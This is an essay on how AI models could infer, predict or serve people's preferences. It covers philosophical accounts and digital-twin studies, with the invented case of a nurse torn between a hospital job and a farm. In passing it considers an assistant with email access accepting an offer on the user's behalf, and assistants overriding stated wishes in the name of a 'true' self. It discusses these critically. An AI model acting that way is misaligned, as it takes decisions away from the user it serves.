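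One attraction is that the resulting rankings can't be circular. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, and the person were offered all three at once. She couldn't take any of them, because a higher-ranked one would always be available. But she has to take one, so a circular ranking is impossible as long as somebody could offer her all three.

The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. If we treat choosing and pricing as two frames, neither bet ranks above the other, and a trader can't use the student's "preferences" to justify both halves of the money pump.

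A rule this cautious may leave a lot undecided. Suppose Ruth has four options: the farm, the hospital, half a week at each, or temporary shifts through an agency. She ranks them in three frames.

| Frame | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a night shift | Farm | Half and half | Hospital | Agency |
| After a quiet week | Hospital | Half and half | Farm | Agency |
| With the pay listed first | Hospital | Half and half | Agency | Farm |

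*Rankings for an invented case.*

The four options make six pairs, and Ruth ranks only two of them the same way in every row. She prefers the hospital to the agency, and half and half to the agency. The assistant can therefore advise her against the agency, but she probably knew that already. It can't rank the farm, the hospital and half and half against each other, and those are the options she is torn between. Adding more frames could remove either of the two consistent rankings but couldn't add new ones.

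Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their rule is "not universally discerning", and they allow refinements, such as setting aside choices that people made while they misunderstood their options. But the ranking then depends largely on which row we remove. Without the night-shift row, five of the six pairs are settled and the hospital comes first. Without the pay row, three are settled, and they show only that the agency comes last. If we trusted the night-shift row alone, the farm would come first. The decisive step is therefore a judgement about when Ruth thinks clearly, which Harsanyi's theory also needed.

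Random error makes the rule even harder to apply. Ana, the invented respondent who leans 90/10 on every question, gives the same answer all ten times on only 35% of her questions. A strict reading of "never" would find no preference on the other 65%, although she has a clear lean on those too. Anyone applying the rule to repeated answers would first have to separate random errors from real effects of the frame.

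### Choosing for someone who will change

Farming might change the already unsteady values Ruth is using to choose between the two lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change their core preferences. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. She thinks people can't know beforehand how good or bad such an experience will be for them, so they can't choose by comparing how life would feel with and without it. She suggests they could instead ask whether they want to find out who they would become.

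Ruth could ask people who have done it. If 200 nurses had taken over farms and most were glad, she would have decent evidence about her own chances, and an AI model might combine such reports better than she could. Richard Pettigrew has argued that people can treat uncertainty about their own future values like any other uncertainty, by giving probabilities to the possibilities. Paul's worry is partly that someone who chose a life purely on statistics about other people would be setting aside her own view of what she was choosing.

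Even if a model could predict a person's future preferences perfectly, those predictions wouldn't always show which choice to recommend. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who knows that if they marry they will prefer to be unmarried, and if they stay unmarried they will prefer to be married. Each choice is worse than the other when judged by the preferences it leads to.

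In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew's answer is to let the person's past, present and future selves all count. The value of an option o is a weighted average,

V(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + w₃u₃(o),

where each u is how much one of the selves values the option, and the weights w add up to one. The future self is the one that would exist if the person took that option.

Suppose the young Ruth who trained as a nurse would give the hospital 9 out of 10 and the farm 3. The present Ruth gives the hospital 6 and the farm 5. If she stays, the future Ruth will give the hospital 6, and if she leaves, the future Ruth will give the farm 9. With weights of 20% for the past, 50% for the present and 30% for the future, the hospital scores higher, 6.6 to 5.8. Changing the weights to 10%, 30% and 60% puts the farm ahead, 7.2 to 6.3.

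Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing the weights, so his formula helps Ruth organise her decision but doesn't settle it. It also assumes that a 9 from a contented farmer means the same as a 9 from an ambitious student. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) further objects that adding up selves in this way ignores the practical unity of a person, who has one life to lead and isn't a committee of people who exist at different times.

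### What Ruth's own word settles

One reason to listen to what Ruth says she wants is that she usually has better evidence about herself than anyone else does. A separate reason is that the decision is hers to make. An AI model with years of data could weaken the first reason. Whether it affects the second depends on what people are doing when they say what they want.

Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people who state a preference often aren't reporting on themselves. If a friend asks Ruth whether she believes the farm makes money, she thinks about the accounts, not her own mind. Similarly, if the friend asks whether she wants the farm, she thinks about the animals, the debts and the distance from her friends. When she says "yes, I want it", she is making up her mind. Moran contrasts this with learning about oneself from evidence, as someone might learn from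 a therapist that they resent their brother. Ruth could learn of a desire that way and still not endorse it.

Better prediction doesn't automatically displace a person's own statement. A waiter who expects a regular customer to order fish may be right nineteen times out of twenty, but he still waits for her to order, because her order is an instruction to the kitchen and not a second forecast. Similarly, if the assistant is 90% sure that Ruth will stay at the hospital, she can treat that as information about her habits, but she can't use it to decide, because it is a forecast of a decision she hasn't made yet.

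Moran's argument doesn't cover everything people say they want. Hunger and cravings often don't depend on reasons, and someone who says "I want another episode" at midnight may just be reporting an urge. A model that has tracked their sleep could judge better than they can how strong that urge is or how long it will last. Much of the evidence on retests is also about reports, such as the choices participants made between fictional kidney patients, which didn't commit them to anything.

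People also fail to carry out their decisions. Suppose Ruth announces that she'll take the farm but never gives notice at the hospital, and is still there a year later, as the model predicted. Moran can reply that predicting what she would do doesn't show what she really wanted, since by staying she may have broken a decision she had really made. I think this is right for a single failure, but it gets less convincing each time. If Ruth decides on the farm every week and drops it a few days later, neither she nor her uncle can plan around what she says. Her word needs some stability to work as a decision, even if there is no hidden preference behind it.

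Choice blindness raises a different problem. Johansson and colleagues' participants explained why they had chosen faces that they had rejected, and later work found that people came to prefer such faces. If sincerely endorsing a choice were enough to give it authority, the experimenter's card trick would have given these people new preferences with as much authority as their old ones. A defender of Moran has to add a condition, such as that nobody has deceived the person about what they chose. The condition would also apply to an assistant with a memory, which could tell Ruth that she had settled on the farm when she hadn't.

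### Speaking for someone's real self

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned that an appealing idea of freedom can become an excuse for force. People sometimes feel divided between a higher self that reasons and a lower self that gives in to impulse, and they think of themselves as free when the higher one is in charge. A party, church or state may then claim to know what the higher self wants better than the person does. If it forces people to do what their "real" selves would have chosen, it can say that it isn't forcing them at all.

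Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation". He objected to the claim that if coercion is for people's own good, they have consented to it. He didn't deny that people can be wrong about their own good, or that it can sometimes be right to coerce them for it. Suppose an assistant with access to Ruth's email accepts the farm on her behalf. If it said that she'll be happier there, it might be right. Saying that she had, deep down, already agreed would be a different and much more dangerous claim.

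Harsanyi and Railton can accept this. Their theories are about what is good for a person and don't imply that others may act on it without asking. In a 1979 reply to Berlin, Charles Taylor pointed out that people can be mistaken about their own purposes, for instance when spite gets in the way of something they care about more. He agreed that it doesn't follow that anyone else should decide for them. But these two claims are much harder to keep separate in a product, because an assistant that acts for users has to turn its view of what they want into emails, bookings and payments.

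### Proposals for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the most ambitious proposal to build idealised preferences into an AI. It suggested that a very powerful AI should act on the wishes humanity would have if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they want to be. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when you know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't get him the diamond.

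Fred's case is easy because he has one clear goal and one false belief. Yudkowsky realised that most cases would be harder, and named three of the difficulties. *Distance* is how far the extrapolated wish is from anything the person would now recognise or accept. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict one another. Ruth's wishes have a lot of muddle, and they also have spread if a month on the farm would change her unpredictably. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and to hold back where they conflict. But he meant his proposal for humanity as a whole, not for an assistant advising one nurse on which job to take.

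The main objections concern the extrapolation. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules could end up entirely blank. If more knowledge and faster thought would turn the first into the second, it's hard to say whose wish the AI would be granting. People also disagree about what counts as becoming wiser, so one friend might send Ruth to a philosophy class and another might send her to church.

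In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable to a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. He points out that different ways of idealising people could lead to different values, and that choosing between them is itself a choice about what to value. His view is closer to Moran's than to Harsanyi's, since he thinks that people can consult their imagined wiser selves but still have to decide which of them to trust. A modest version of the idea is still defensible. Ruth could get some sleep, read the accounts and then consider what else she needs to know, approving each step before she takes it. She would control the process, though her uncle might sell before she got very far.

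Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences of any kind can be the target for a general assistant. They accept that informed preferences help when people are only learning what they already want. But if Ruth's values change because she has drifted or chosen a new way of life, her later preferences needn't be more rational than her earlier ones. An AI that serves only her current preferences may also push them in directions that are easier to satisfy.

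"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Following preferences may be good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are happy to trade quality against cost. A general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. It would admit that it is uncertain about what the user wants, and would be careful about assuming that preferences from one setting apply in another. When a choice is hard, it would help the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would also respect the user's deeper values, let those values change without manipulating the user, and refuse to harm other people.

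This lets the assistant do its job well for Ruth without knowing her true preference. It could show her the farm's accounts, mention that most of her farm answers came after night shifts, and ask what she makes of that, without having to tell her that she really wants to stay.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a user's values can take priority over an immediate request, so the assistant still has to judge what those values are and when a request conflicts with them. If it gets this wrong, it will override what the user wants in the name of their "true" self, as Berlin warned. The standards also have to come from people's moral judgements, which the dilemma studies found can change within a week.

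Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that many people discussing a standard for months should do better than one person answering alone, and that a standard for assistants doesn't need to rank every user's options. This reply seems plausible for rules against deception or pressure, but less so for deciding which changes in a person's values are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to draw that line.

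## Whether AI models predict people better than people do themselves

Ruth's assistant could help her without knowing her true preference, but some commentators say that such systems know people better than they know themselves. This claim could mean four things, and researchers can test the three that concern what a person will later say, do or feel. In much of this testing, researchers check whether a model predicts a person's next answer better than the person's previous answer does, mainly using digital twins.

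### A thousand interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each about their lives, families, health, money and politics. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. They also played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to give to someone else. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

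The researchers had a language model answer as each participant would. They gave it demographic details, a short self-description, the participant's other survey answers, the interview transcript, or the transcript and survey answers together. They withheld the answers it had to predict and left out 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

The 2024 version of the study became known for one figure: the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. This is a *retest-normalised accuracy*, a model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency on retest. The current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and gives 88% for interviews alone and 92% for interviews and survey answers combined. It puts GPT-4o, the model used earlier, at 83% for interviews. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops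 simulations of this kind.)

| Way of predicting a survey answer | Accuracy | Divided by people's own 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |
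| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

*Accuracies from Park and colleagues. The last column divides the averages; their own normalised figures differ by up to a point.*

The second row gives a baseline for the 92%: predicting the most common answer to each question for every participant would score 75%. Simulations based on the interview close half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and those based on both the interview and survey answers close two thirds. The simulations therefore learned a good deal about individuals.

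The model learned some facts about people's lives from the interviews. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and information from which to infer the answers to another four in ten. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. It can predict that answer correctly without knowing what she wants. The model also needed much less than two hours of conversation. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

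No simulation matched participants' answers as closely as their own two sets of answers, given two weeks apart, matched each other. On questions with ordered answers, such as "too little", "about right" and "too much", the best simulation correlated with participants' answers at 0.64, while participants' two sets of answers correlated at 0.76. By the square-root rule, a perfect measure of their stable views would correlate with their answers at √0.76, or 0.87.

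An assistant could have both the earlier answer and the simulation, however. Suppose the simulation correlates at 0.64 with each of a person's two answers. The best weighted combination of the simulation and the first answer then correlates with the second at R, where

R² = (0.76² + 0.64² − 2 × 0.76 × 0.64 × 0.64)/(1 − 0.64²) = 0.62.

R is therefore 0.79, slightly better than with the earlier answer alone. Asking the person the same question again and averaging the two answers would give 0.81, so on these figures, repeating the question would improve the prediction more than adding everything the model inferred from a two-hour interview and a long survey.

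Two weeks is a short gap, which makes a person's earlier answer a better predictor of their later one. On 108 of the 131 comparable questions, participants were more consistent over two weeks than people in the General Social Survey's own panels were over two years. An assistant that talks to a user every day might well predict the user's current answer better than an answer the user gave two years ago.

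### What a score of 100% means

A model's retest-normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, both repeat their own answers 82% of the time. Ana leans 90/10 on each question, so a model that always predicts her more likely answer is right 90% of the time, and its normalised accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or 110%. Ben answers 36 questions by coin toss, so the same kind of model scores 0.82/0.82, or 100%, and no model can be expected to score higher for him.

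Someone who picks one of two options with probability p repeats their own answer with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that knows which way they lean therefore has a normalised accuracy of

p/(p² + (1 − p)²).

| Lean on each question | Person repeats their answer | Model that knows the lean | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60/40 | 52% | 60% | 115% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 70% | 121% |
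| 80/20 | 68% | 80% | 118% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 90% | 110% |
| 100/0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A program can score above 100% without deep knowledge of anyone. If everybody leans 70/30 towards the same option, a program that always names that option scores 121% with no information about individuals. Ana could also match the model's 110% by predicting that she will choose the options she favours.

The averaging method can also raise the scores. Park and colleagues report a normalised score of 1.00 on the Big Five for simulations based on interviews and survey answers. But the simulations' average correlation with participants was 0.86, and participants' average correlation with their own retest answers was 0.95. Dividing the first average by the second gives 0.91. The published figure is presumably an average of each person's ratio, which gives inconsistent people a lot of influence. For example,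 if a model scores 0.80 for someone whose retest correlation is 1.00, and 0.60 for someone whose retest correlation is 0.50, the ratios are 0.8 and 1.2. They average 1, even though the model's average score (0.70) is lower than the people's (0.75).

### Steadier than the people they imitate

Park and colleagues also ran the simulations of 200 participants twice and compared the results with the same participants' retests.

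| | Interview simulation, two runs | Participants, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, General Social Survey | 96% | 80% |
| Same answer, Big Five questions | 92% | 58% |
| Same choice, economic games | 89% | 53% |

Repeating the simulation detects only the randomness in the model's output. The model received identical input both times, so it could misunderstand a transcript the same way twice. Its consistency therefore does not show that it has found people's stable preferences beneath the noise in their answers. A program that gave everybody the most common survey answer would repeat itself 100% of the time and be right 59.3% of the time.

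In the economic games, the interview simulations made the same choice in 89% of cases but were poor at predicting which participants were more generous or trusting than others. Within each game, their choices correlated with participants' at 0.11 on average. Participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. People were much less steady than their simulations, but their earlier choices predicted their later ones much better than the simulations did.

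A steady portrait can mislead even when its predictions are as good as possible. A model that gives fixed answers to the 36 questions on which Ben tosses a coin will be right half the time, which is the best any model can do. But its answers make him look as if he had 36 preferences he lacks. The portrait of Ana would also be steadier than she is, but it would be true because she leans one way on every question. We can't tell from the simulation's consistency which of the two a real user resembles.

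### Scoring well with the average answer

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who had answered 500 questions over three rounds. They gave a model most of each person's answers and had it predict the answers to 88 other questions in 17 tasks, such as judging a doctor's decision or choosing whether to buy products at given prices. The participants answered the same 88 questions again in a fourth round. The twins were 71.7% accurate, which is 88% of the participants' own retest accuracy of 81.7%.

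Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is high because most answers earn partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 83%. A program that always answers 4 on that scale scores at least 50%. The twins' gain over random guessing was 56% as large as the gap between random guessing and people's consistency with their own answers.

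In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) later ran 19 studies with the same participants to test the twins on new questions, such as whether people would share an article or apply for a job.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Everything: answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
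| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

*From Peng and colleagues, averaged over up to 164 outcomes.*

A model that knew nothing about the person made 88% of the total improvement over random answers. The full record added a little over one point of accuracy, and had no significant advantage over 14 demographic details. It helped more with the correlation across people, which measures whether the people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves, but 0.20 is still weak. (The correlation of 0.08 without any personal information may seem odd. It presumably arises because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the version.)

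Accuracy can be high even when this correlation is low. For example, suppose Ines and Omar answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Ines answers 90, 40 and 30, and Omar answers 70, 60 and 10. Their average answers are 80, 50 and 20.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across the three questions | Correlation across the two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average answers, for both | 90% | 0.93 | None: both get the same prediction |
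| Omar's answers for Ines, and hers for Omar | 80% | 0.74 | −1 |

A model that predicts the average answer for both Ines and Omar gets excellent scores on the first two measures without distinguishing between the two people. Even a model that confuses Ines with Omar does quite well, because it still predicts high answers to the first question and low answers to the third. Only the correlation across people shows that the model has mixed them up.

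Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that much of the accuracy reported for digital twins comes from average answers. When they reconstructed the test by Toubia and colleagues, the twins scored 72.7%, but predicting each person's answer with the average of other participants' answers scored 75.6%. The average also beat the models in the three other datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

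Guessing the average answer, which ignores Ines completely, can get 75.6%, so a twin's 72.7% isn't evidence that its predictions reflect anything specific to her. The average does have an advantage, because it comes from real people's answers to the same question, which the model did not have. That would make the comparison unfair if the average were a rival product, but here it is only a check on what the score measures.

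Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, which left how much that person differed from other people. These differences correlated at 0.61 between the two rounds, so about 61% of their variance was stable and the rest was noise. Most of the stable variance was specific to the question, like the private taste in the studies of faces and voices. Only a tenth of it came from some people giving generally higher answers than others.

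The twins explained 5.3% of the variance in these departures, a correlation of 0.23. The person's earlier answer correlated with them at 0.61, and a perfect measure would correlate at √0.61, or 0.78. People's inconsistency therefore can't be the main reason the twins predicted poorly, because much of the individual variation they missed was stable.

### When models do tell people apart

These results seem to contradict the interview study, in which the best simulation beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. The subject of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The General Social Survey covers religion, politics, family and work, which the interview participants had talked about for two hours. Many of the repeated tasks in Twin-2K-500 are puzzles from behavioural economics, and answers to a personality questionnaire are little help in predicting how someone judges a gamble.

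Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about policy support, the digital twins captured 13.4 percentage points of the variance in question-specific departures. On 29 questions from other tasks, they captured only 0.4 points, although stable differences between people were nearly as large on those questions.

Missing information isn't the whole explanation. A simple statistical model was given the same personal records and trained on other participants' answers to each question. It explained 15.4% of the variance in people's departures, about three times as much as the twins did. So the records contained information that the language model either didn't use or couldn't connect to the question without seeing other people's answers.

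Training a model on human answers helps mainly when it will predict answers to the same questions. The most accurate model in the interview study had trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting. Using a collection of 210 social science experiments, Ahn and colleagues found that a trained model explained 7.6% of people's departures from the average in studies it had seen, but only 0.7% in new ones.

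The problem seems to persist with newer or different models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, six other models predicted the Twin-2K-500 tasks with 67.8% to 72.0% accuracy, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the same dataset and found that twins could reproduce an experiment's average effect while giving little information about which individuals differed from it.

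A digital twin's usefulness to a user depends on the question. A twin built from long conversations about politics and religion may predict fairly well how the user will answer another question about politics, but be almost useless for predicting how much the user would pay for a hotel room. Its overall accuracy score wouldn't show this difference.

### Answers that come from the model

When a model has little information about someone's view, it still has to answer, and its answers can lean heavily in one direction. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected them from a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of participants refused, but only 4% of their digital twins did. In another task, the twins always chose the strategy most likely to win, while people chose it about 30% of the time.

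A defender might argue that the twins' low accuracy is a strength because the twins reflect what people would want if they thought more clearly. Toubia and colleagues ask whether twins should be seen as "improved" humans. The argument is at least plausible for the winning strategy, because almost anyone who understood the task would want to win more often.

But the twins also differed from people on policy, where there was no mistake to correct. About 45% of participants supported increased deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. Replacing a user's politics with a model's default doesn't reveal what the user would think if they were calmer. The vaccine case is less clear, since refusing could be sensible for someone who doubts they would catch the flu. To show that a twin had predicted someone's idealised preference, researchers would need to let the person think it over under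 agreed conditions and see whether they came to agree with the twin's answer.

### Forecasting oneself

The retests in these studies don't show whether a model predicts people better than they predict themselves, because participants answered the questions again without first predicting what they would say.

Psychologists have found that self-forecasts can be badly wrong on average. In a 2000 study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, 83% of students forecast that they would buy a daffodil in a charity sale, and they expected 56% of other students to buy one. In fact, 43% did. Even if every buyer had forecast correctly, only 60% of the forecasts would have been right (the 43% who bought, plus the 17% who said they wouldn't). Predicting that nobody would buy one would have been right 57% of the time.

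The students may still have known something about themselves that others didn't. In 2006, Epley and Dunning reported that people's predictions about themselves were more biased than other people's predictions about them, but better at distinguishing who would act from who wouldn't. A model given only the average could correct the students' optimism but couldn't identify which of them would buy. The best predictor would probably combine the average with the students' own forecasts, lowering every forecast while keeping the differences between them.

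The best-known comparison of ways to predict enjoyment is a 2009 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some first saw the man's profile and photograph, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Seeing the other woman's report instead of the profile cut the average error by about half, although most women believed the profile would be more useful.

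The stranger knew nothing about the woman making the forecast, but her report helped because the two women's experiences had something in common. In Hönekopp's study of attractiveness, about half of people's stable taste was shared, and one person's rating of a face correlated with another's at roughly 0.38. A large crowd's average rating would correlate with one person's rating at about √0.38, or 0.62. An AI model with thousands of reports could therefore beat someone's own forecast without knowing anything specific about them.

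A model would have less of an advantage where tastes differ more. Among Bruder and colleagues' listeners, private taste made up 74% of stable taste for pop singing, and people's ratings were noisier. A large crowd's average would correlate with one listener's ratings at only about 0.36. People are also likely to forecast better when they know the experience well, so a model that is more accurate than they are about a five-minute date with a stranger might still be less accurate about an evening with an old friend.

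### Personality from an interview

When people say that a model knows them, they sometimes mean more broadly that it can describe their character. Park and colleagues tested this by having the simulations fill in the Big Five questionnaire, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When the simulations were given only the interview, their trait profiles correlated with the participants' own at 0.83 on average. Participants' profiles from two rounds of answering the questionnaire themselves correlated at 0.95.

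These numbers have the same weakness as the correlation across questions for Ines and Omar. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. In the data from Toubia and colleagues, the averages on a five-point scale were 4.0 for agreeableness, 3.9 for conscientiousness, 3.8 for openness, 2.9 for extraversion and 2.7 for neuroticism. Predicting those averages for everybody would match the general pattern of many people's answers. In the interview study, simulations given only demographic details reached a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points, the same as predicting the sample average for every participant.

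Comparing people on one trait at a time is a harder test. Simulations based on interviews correlated with participants' scores at 0.56 on average, or 0.61 after correcting for noise. Participants' own earlier and later scores correlated at 0.86. So the simulations captured some real differences in how anxious or outgoing people were, but much less than participants could report by filling in a questionnaire.

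A model can predict a person's traits better than friends do, which is different from predicting them better than the person does. In a 2015 study, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell predicted people's Big Five personality scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's descriptions of themselves, compared with 0.49 for friends' descriptions.

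Both studies used self-reports as the standard for accuracy, so, as with OpenAI's test of ChatGPT's memory, no result could show that the model was more accurate than the person. To test that claim, researchers need evidence other than the person's own description, such as what the person later does. Youyou and colleagues began to do this by comparing how well the model's personality scores and people's own scores predicted outcomes such as substance use. The model's scores were better predictors of some outcomes.

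That is some evidence that the model captured information the questionnaire had missed. But liking pages about cannabis is a fairly direct clue to drug use, and Youyou and colleagues compared the model with people's personality scores without asking people to forecast their own drug use.

### Patients who can't answer

In intensive care, doctors may have to decide whether to continue treating an unconscious patient who left no instructions. They usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices in hypothetical scenarios 68% of the time. Guessing between treatment and no treatment would be right half the time, and 100% is not a realistic expectation because patients' own treatment preferences can change.

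Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. It would use a survey of many people's treatment preferences, along with characteristics such as age, to estimate what a particular patient would choose. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024, using a language model trained on material from the patient, such as emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions, so that it could estimate the individual's own choice rather than what people of the same age and sex would choose.

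The case for using a model's prediction is strongest when a patient can no longer decide, because Moran's distinction between predicting a decision and making one matters less then. Ruth can reject her assistant's forecast by choosing the farm, but somebody has to predict what an unconscious patient would want, and a distressed relative's guess may be no better than a model's.

Critics object to deciding someone's treatment by statistics about other people. Nathaniel Sharadin compared this in 2018 to a problem in law, where a court wouldn't normally hold one spectator liable for sneaking into a stadium just because most of the crowd had. Personalisation partly answers the objection, since the evidence would come from the patient's own words, but only if the prediction depends on those words. The digital-twin studies suggest it might not when the words are about other subjects. A model given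 twenty years of emails about gardening and grandchildren would still produce an answer about ventilators, even though the emails may contain little about them.

Another objection is that patients may care who decides as well as what is decided. A father might prefer his daughter's judgement to a more accurate prediction, because he trusts her or wants to spare her the feeling that a computer overruled her. Supporters can reply that a prediction could inform the daughter without replacing her, and that people could say in advance whether they want one. But a precise-looking percentage may be hard to ignore, especially for a relative afraid of making a mistake.

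Any such predictor would also need testing against the choices of patients who can still speak, separately for those who would accept a treatment and those who would refuse it. On the vaccine question, for example, if 45 people in 100 would refuse and a model predicts only four refusals, it wrongly predicts that at least 41 of them would accept. A hospital could correct the total by comparing the model's predictions with real patients' answers, but as Wang and colleagues point out, this can't add information about individuals that the predictions lack. The adjusted model might predict 45 refusals and still assign many of them to the wrong patients.

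## What people say they want compared with what they do

Most users keep giving an assistant new evidence of what they want, through both what they say and what they do. The two can conflict, as when someone asks for more serious news and then spends the evening reading celebrity gossip. People can regret how they spent an evening, which is a reason to doubt the common view that behaviour is more reliable evidence because talk takes no effort. Experiments can measure whether words or behaviour better predict what a person will do next, but they can't show whether prediction is the right test.

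### Showing an agent or telling it

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares people's written instructions with their past choices as ways of telling an AI agent what to do. Participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. They could look back at their choices while writing, and an agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write well. They then made 13 new choices from similar pairs. For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the earlier choices, another received only the instructions, and both predicted the new choices. The analysis covers 267 adults in the United States.

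The agent with the earlier choices matched 74% of the new ones, and the agent with the instructions matched 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%, so the instructions gave about two thirds of the improvement that the choices did. Two earlier choices, if they weren't easy ones, worked as well as the instructions.

The two agents made different predictions for a quarter of the pairs. Each pair has only two lotteries, so exactly one agent was right each time. If a is the share of these disagreements in which the agent based on choices was right, the overall gap in accuracy between the agents is 0.25 × (2a − 1). The gap was about 0.034 before rounding, so a is about 0.57. This means that when a person's choices and instructions led to different predictions, the predictions based on choices were right slightly more often.

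The choices did better than the instructions for 46% of people, the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Ellis and Huang take this as a sign that different methods suit different people. But with only 13 pairs per person, luck would produce a similar split even if everyone were alike. If the two methods had a 25% chance of disagreeing on each pair, and the choices were right in 57% of disagreements, we would expect the choices to win for 49% of people, the instructions for 29%, and a tie for 22%.

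The same problem affects a test of whether people know which method suits them. Participants picked one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which isn't significantly better than chance. If the more accurate agent often won by luck, participants couldn't have known which to pick, so the result may not reflect poor self-knowledge.

People's own instructions seem to have done worse because they left out information that can be put into words. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from their 13 choices, an agent using the description matched 73% of the new choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own instructions averaged 239.

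Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar results, except that GPT-5.4's match rate was only 71% with its own descriptions, though it reached 74% with Claude's. When the models had both kinds of information and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

### Why the scoring favours choices

This experiment treated whatever the person chose next as the right answer. That favours choice data, partly because the new pairs were similar to the old ones. Two had the same lotteries with ten times the stakes, and many of the others had only slightly different numbers. The experiment also counted a person's choices as correct even if they broke a rule the person meant to follow.

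Some of the pairs tested for a well-known inconsistency. Many people who prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40 switch to the $40 when both chances are divided by four, leaving a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under standard theory they shouldn't switch, because dividing both sides of a comparison by four doesn't change which is larger. Participants could show up to four inconsistencies of this general kind. Each one was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the match rate for instructions, but only 2.6 points for choices. Among people who showed none, the gap between the two agents was not significant.

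Ellis and Huang suggest that inconsistent choosers have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But these choosers may instead have written down a simple rule they believed in and then failed to follow it. If the woman had written "take the higher average payment", an agent following her rule would take the $40 gamble both times, and the experiment would count its choice on the first pair as wrong. Whether the agent or the woman made the mistake depends on which of her answers reflects what she really wants, and we can't tell that from the match rate.

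An agent that acts for someone has to follow instructions as well as predict what that person would choose. If a user writes "never take a bet that could leave me with nothing", an agent that takes such a bet because the user once did has disobeyed, even if the user would have taken it too. Claude's tendency to follow instructions may therefore be good behaviour in an agent, even though instructions predict the user's choices less accurately than past choices do.

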